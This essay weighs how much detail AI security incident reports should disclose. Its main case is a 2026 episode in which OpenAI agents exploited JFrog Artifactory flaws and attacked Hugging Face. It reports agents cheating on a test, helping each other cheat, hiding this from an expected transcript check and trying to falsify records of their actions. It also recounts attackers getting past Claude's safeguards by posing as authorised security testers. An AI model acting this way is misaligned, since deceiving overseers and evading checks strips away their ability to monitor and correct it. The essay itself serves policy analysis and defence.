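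According to ToolsLib (2026), the notes did include a warning that several flaws could combine into a critical attack if a customer had turned on anonymous access, which is off by default. A customer who had left it off might reasonably have decided to delay the update.

CVE-2026-66384, a flaw that OpenAI's agents exploited in July, shows what customers lost through this reticence. JFrog's entry for it, published on August 12, had a one-sentence description and a middling severity score of 5.3 out of 10, as Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) records. On August 26 OpenAI's report revealed that its agents had used the flaw. The next day CISA added it to the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited, with a deadline of September 10 for action. CISA didn't say who had exploited it, but OpenAI's agents are the obvious candidates. The dates suggest that the report prompted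 the listing. If so, the detailed account gave defenders a warning that the terse advisory had not given them.

Journalists at The Stack were also confused, describing CVE-2026-66384 as the critical flaw that the agents had used to escape. According to OpenAI's report, the flaw was tied to a separate attempt to tamper with OpenAI's test systems, and that attempt played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

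Other people later carried out attacks using at least one of the flaws credited to OpenAI in July. MITRE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026), the official record of that flaw, names an OpenAI researcher as its finder. CISA's note in the record, dated July 27, reports no exploitation. By August 15 attackers were combining the flaw with another, CVE-2026-42018, to take control of servers that their owners hadn't updated. The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026) reports that Wiz, a cloud security company, saw such attacks until September 8. The attacks worked even with anonymous access turned off. It isn't clear whether OpenAI's agents had used CVE-2026-42016 themselves or whether the researcher found it separately. There seem to be no reports of attacks using the other flaws fixed in July.

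Even a very short account can help attackers while leaving out what defenders need. The public description of CVE-2026-42016 is a single sentence, reproduced in *CVE-2026-42016* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. It identifies the check that the software failed to make, which shows a skilled attacker where to look, but it doesn't cover how likely an attack was or what settings would protect a customer.

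The most serious flaw, CVE-2026-82329, became known later. It let anyone who could reach an Artifactory server become its administrator, and it worked with the default settings. JFrog released a patch on August 28, two days after OpenAI's report. A public exploit appeared on September 1, and attacks began the same day. Fastly, which carries internet traffic for other companies, counted about 406,000 attempts on September 2 but couldn't say how many succeeded.

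| Date in 2026 | What became public | Known attacks on other organisations' Artifactory servers |
|---|---|---|
| July 27 | JFrog's July fixes, and the one-sentence description of CVE-2026-42016 | None |
| August 5 | OpenAI's talk at Black Hat | None |
| August 12 | A fix for CVE-2026-42018 in an older version of Artifactory | None |
| August 15 | | Attackers combine CVE-2026-42016 and CVE-2026-42018 |
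| August 26 | OpenAI's 37-page report | The same attacks continue |
| August 28 | The patch for CVE-2026-82329 | The same attacks continue |
| September 1 | An exploit for CVE-2026-82329 | Attackers start using CVE-2026-82329 as well |

### Whether the publicity drew attackers

The accounts may have been an attention hazard, in Bostrom's sense, even if they gave no useful instructions. By early August, anyone who followed technology news knew that AI models had found several previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, and that some of the world's most valuable software companies used it. That knowledge would have helped an attacker choose where to look next.

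The history of CVE-2026-42018 gives this idea some support. JFrog fixed the flaw in one version of Artifactory on April 28, and a skilled reader could have learned of it from then on by comparing the old and new code. But Wiz saw no attacks until August 15, soon after the publicity.

Other explanations also fit those dates. The attack needed both flaws, and the description of CVE-2026-42016 wasn't published until July 27. The fix for the older version of Artifactory appeared three days before the first attacks, so attackers may have studied it, as they study many patches. OpenAI's long report can't have started the attacks, which began 11 days before it was published. The Black Hat talk could have contributed, but nobody has shown that the attackers watched it.

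The attacks on CVE-2026-82329 hardly need a special explanation, because flaws like this attract attackers whether or not the software has been in the news. The flaw could be exploited without a password, affected a widely used program and scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Attackers also had a patch to study and, within four days, someone else's exploit to copy.

Publicity might have mattered earlier, by encouraging somebody to look for the flaw. The Stack notes that JFrog credited nobody with finding it, that OpenAI's report doesn't mention it and that its origin is unclear. If a friendly researcher went looking because of the Hugging Face story and told JFrog, the attention first helped defenders, who got a patch, and then attackers, who benefited from the patch and the exploit. If JFrog found the flaw in a routine check, the accounts played no part in its discovery.

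Records of internet scanning would be a better test of this than the public dates. Security companies record who scans the internet for particular kinds of server. They could count scans for Artifactory before and after July 27 and compare them with scans for similar products that weren't in the news. A rise in Artifactory scans that began before any new patch or exploit would be good evidence that publicity alone attracted attackers.

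The attention had a limited effect on the owners of these servers. *More JFrog Artifactory Bugs Are Under Attack, and All Three Have Patches* (Smith, 2026) reports the share of servers scanned by Wiz that were still exposed to each flaw: 49% two weeks after the patch for CVE-2026-82329, 62% after a month for CVE-2026-42018, and 59% after six weeks for CVE-2026-42016. Kenna Security found that organisations typically fix half of their vulnerable machines in the first month, so owners seem to have fixed the flaw that came with a prominent warning faster than usual and the other two more slowly. The comparison is rough, because Wiz counted all the servers it scanned and Kenna counted only those that had been vulnerable.

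These attacks had real victims. At the end of September, *OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026) reported that attackers had broken into the Artifactory server of a European open-source organisation.

The episode is weak evidence against publishing incident accounts and somewhat stronger evidence against publishing exploits soon after a patch. The largest burst of attack traffic came the day after the exploit appeared, while no known attack after the detailed reports needed the information in them. But the Artifactory case also shows that a vendor can disclose too little, since customers received vague notices for three weeks before attacks began.

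### An espionage report without technical traces

An earlier account drew the opposite complaint, that it was of too little use to defenders. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published in November 2025, Anthropic said that a group had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic believed the Chinese government sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. The group got past Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to do authorised security testing.

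Anthropic described the stages of the campaign and the kinds of tools involved, most of them ordinary open-source security tools. It published no indicators of compromise, so other companies had no traces of the group to look for in their own systems. Kevin Beaumont, who had named BlueKeep, and other security researchers criticised the omission. Some of them doubted the account itself, because outsiders had nothing to check it against.

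Anthropic said it had notified the affected organisations and the authorities, so the people most at risk may have received the details privately. Indicators of compromise may also have been less useful than usual, because an attacker who uses common tools leaves the same traces as many others and can change addresses quickly. Even so, indicators are about the safest technical detail a company can publish. By leaving them out, Anthropic gave up some credibility and some defensive value for little obvious gain in safety.

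The information the report did disclose was closer to an idea hazard. A government-backed group had put an AI system in charge of most of an intrusion, and it had partly worked. That could encourage other groups. But the report also said that Claude had sometimes exaggerated its findings and invented login details, which would have discouraged some of them. No later attack has been convincingly traced to the report, but this is poor evidence that it was harmless, because the idea was already common and an attacker wouldn't announce where it came from.

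Hugging Face's timeline was more useful in this respect. The security company Elastic used it in an article about detecting this sort of attack, and could discuss specific behaviour that a defender's software might flag.

### What defenders need from the attack itself

Hugging Face's investigation shows why a written account isn't always enough. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers and needed to work out which passwords and keys they had touched, and which actions were real attacks rather than decoys. It could not have learned this from a summary, so it had to examine the actual commands and payloads. It used AI to do this in hours, and said the work would usually take days.

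Hugging Face first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs within the company. METR's team had similar trouble analysing the agents' transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI turned off the filters for the team.

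These filters usually allow general discussion of an incident but block the code, much the same distinction that people who guard attack tools make. This is sensible for most users, but it fails the few who have the code because somebody has just used it on them. A company could give known investigators an exemption in advance, as OpenAI did for METR. Hugging Face recommended that defenders have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.

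None of this requires publishing the attack code. Hugging Face already had its logs, and OpenAI gave METR the transcripts under an agreement. JFrog needed to know exactly how the agents had exploited Artifactory, and OpenAI told it privately, then helped it reproduce the flaws and check the patches. Such arrangements leave out the defenders nobody thinks to include, such as a university with its own Artifactory server, which had no such access in August and had to rely on the public notices.

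### AI models as readers

Accounts of AI incidents carry a risk that reports on malware such as Mirai don't, because a model can read about other models' misbehaviour, either while working on a task or during training.

The Hugging Face incident includes examples of the first kind. METR found that the agents used the published ExploitGym paper to work out how the test generated its secret answers, which helped them cheat. The paper also led them to expect a check of their transcripts that OpenAI wasn't using, and they took a long detour as a result. OpenAI reports that, on July 19, agents in its test environment downloaded a public exploit for a recently disclosed Linux flaw and adapted it to their machine. These models could find new flaws themselves but still used finished code when it was available. A published exploit can evidently save work for an AI attacker, as it does for a human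 one.

A stranger possibility is that models learn from incident accounts during training. A language model learns from text how various characters behave, including AI systems. If much of the text about AI systems describes them as deceitful, the model may come to treat deceit as normal behaviour for something like itself.

Anthropic researchers found this effect in experiments reported in *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025). They gave a model extra training on invented documents that discussed Claude's supposed habit of gaming its tests but did not show how to do it. The model then gamed tests more often than one trained on documents that denied the habit. Further training of the kind developers normally use removed the most serious misbehaviour, though weaker effects could remain.

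A less deliberate case came to light in May 2025, when Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it were the deceptive AI in an earlier research experiment. The company traced this to about 150,000 raw transcripts from the experiment, which had been published and had ended up in the training data. The transcripts showed the behaviour as well as describing it. Anthropic corrected the behaviour with more training before release.

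For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models from scratch on different mixtures of text. Adding many documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often on the researchers' tests. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of harmful choices from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't eliminate them. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and leading developers do much more of this later training.

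The experiments are weak evidence that OpenAI's report will make future models worse. They used large numbers of documents written for the purpose, whereas a 37-page report is a tiny part of a model's training data. Press coverage adds more text about the incident, but novels and films have described treacherous machines for a century, so keeping one incident quiet would barely change the training data.

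The risk is a better reason to be careful with transcripts. Releasing all 1,300 transcripts that METR saw would add many millions of words in which agents cheat, help each other cheat and discuss how to hide it. Some of the messages might also influence a model that reads them later, as quoted attack prompts can. A publisher can reduce the risk by adding a *canary string*, an unusual sequence of characters that lets AI developers find a document and exclude it from their training data. Adding one takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers look for the string and people who copy the text keep it in.

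An account can also include the agents that behaved well. At least one agent that came across the July message board recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Including such examples makes the account more accurate and, if Tice and colleagues are right, could benefit future models.

### What new rules would make public

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models that took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A report to the office must include the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Such a report is close to the short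 summary that carries the least risk of misuse, and the law doesn't require code, prompts or transcripts.

The public sees even less, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish an annual summary that combines incidents and removes the companies' names. It must leave out anything that would endanger public safety, security or trade secrets. Such a summary could show whether incidents are becoming more common, but an Artifactory customer couldn't have used it to learn which flaw to fix.

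It is also unclear whether the law covers an incident like the one in July. One of its categories is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The category excludes tests designed to bring out such deception. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records of their actions during a test, but that test was meant to measure hacking. A lawyer could argue that the law covers this or that it doesn't, and because the reports are confidential, outsiders might never learn which position a company took.

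According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically. It also wants much deeper investigations of the worst ones, led or reviewed by independent researchers who could run the models involved and analyse their training data.

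METR's proposal would give investigators far more dangerous material than SB 53 gives the state, but the public would mainly need their conclusions. METR's agreement with OpenAI left out several questions that METR thinks an investigation should answer, including whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. An investigator could answer all of these publicly without publishing any attack code. The standard reports with fixed categories that Pustozerova and colleagues suggest would be safer still, but they would probably have missed the finding that the agents were hiding their cheating from a check that didn't exist.

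It is harder to settle who should decide what to remove. In the July review, OpenAI had the final say and used it largely to protect its intellectual property. Some critics want investigators who are as independent as those who examine air crashes and have the same access. SB 53 offers a more modest model in its rules for the safety documents that companies must publish. A company may redact these documents, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years. Applying the same rule to incident reports would help readers tell whether a company removed details to prevent an attack or to keep them from competitors.
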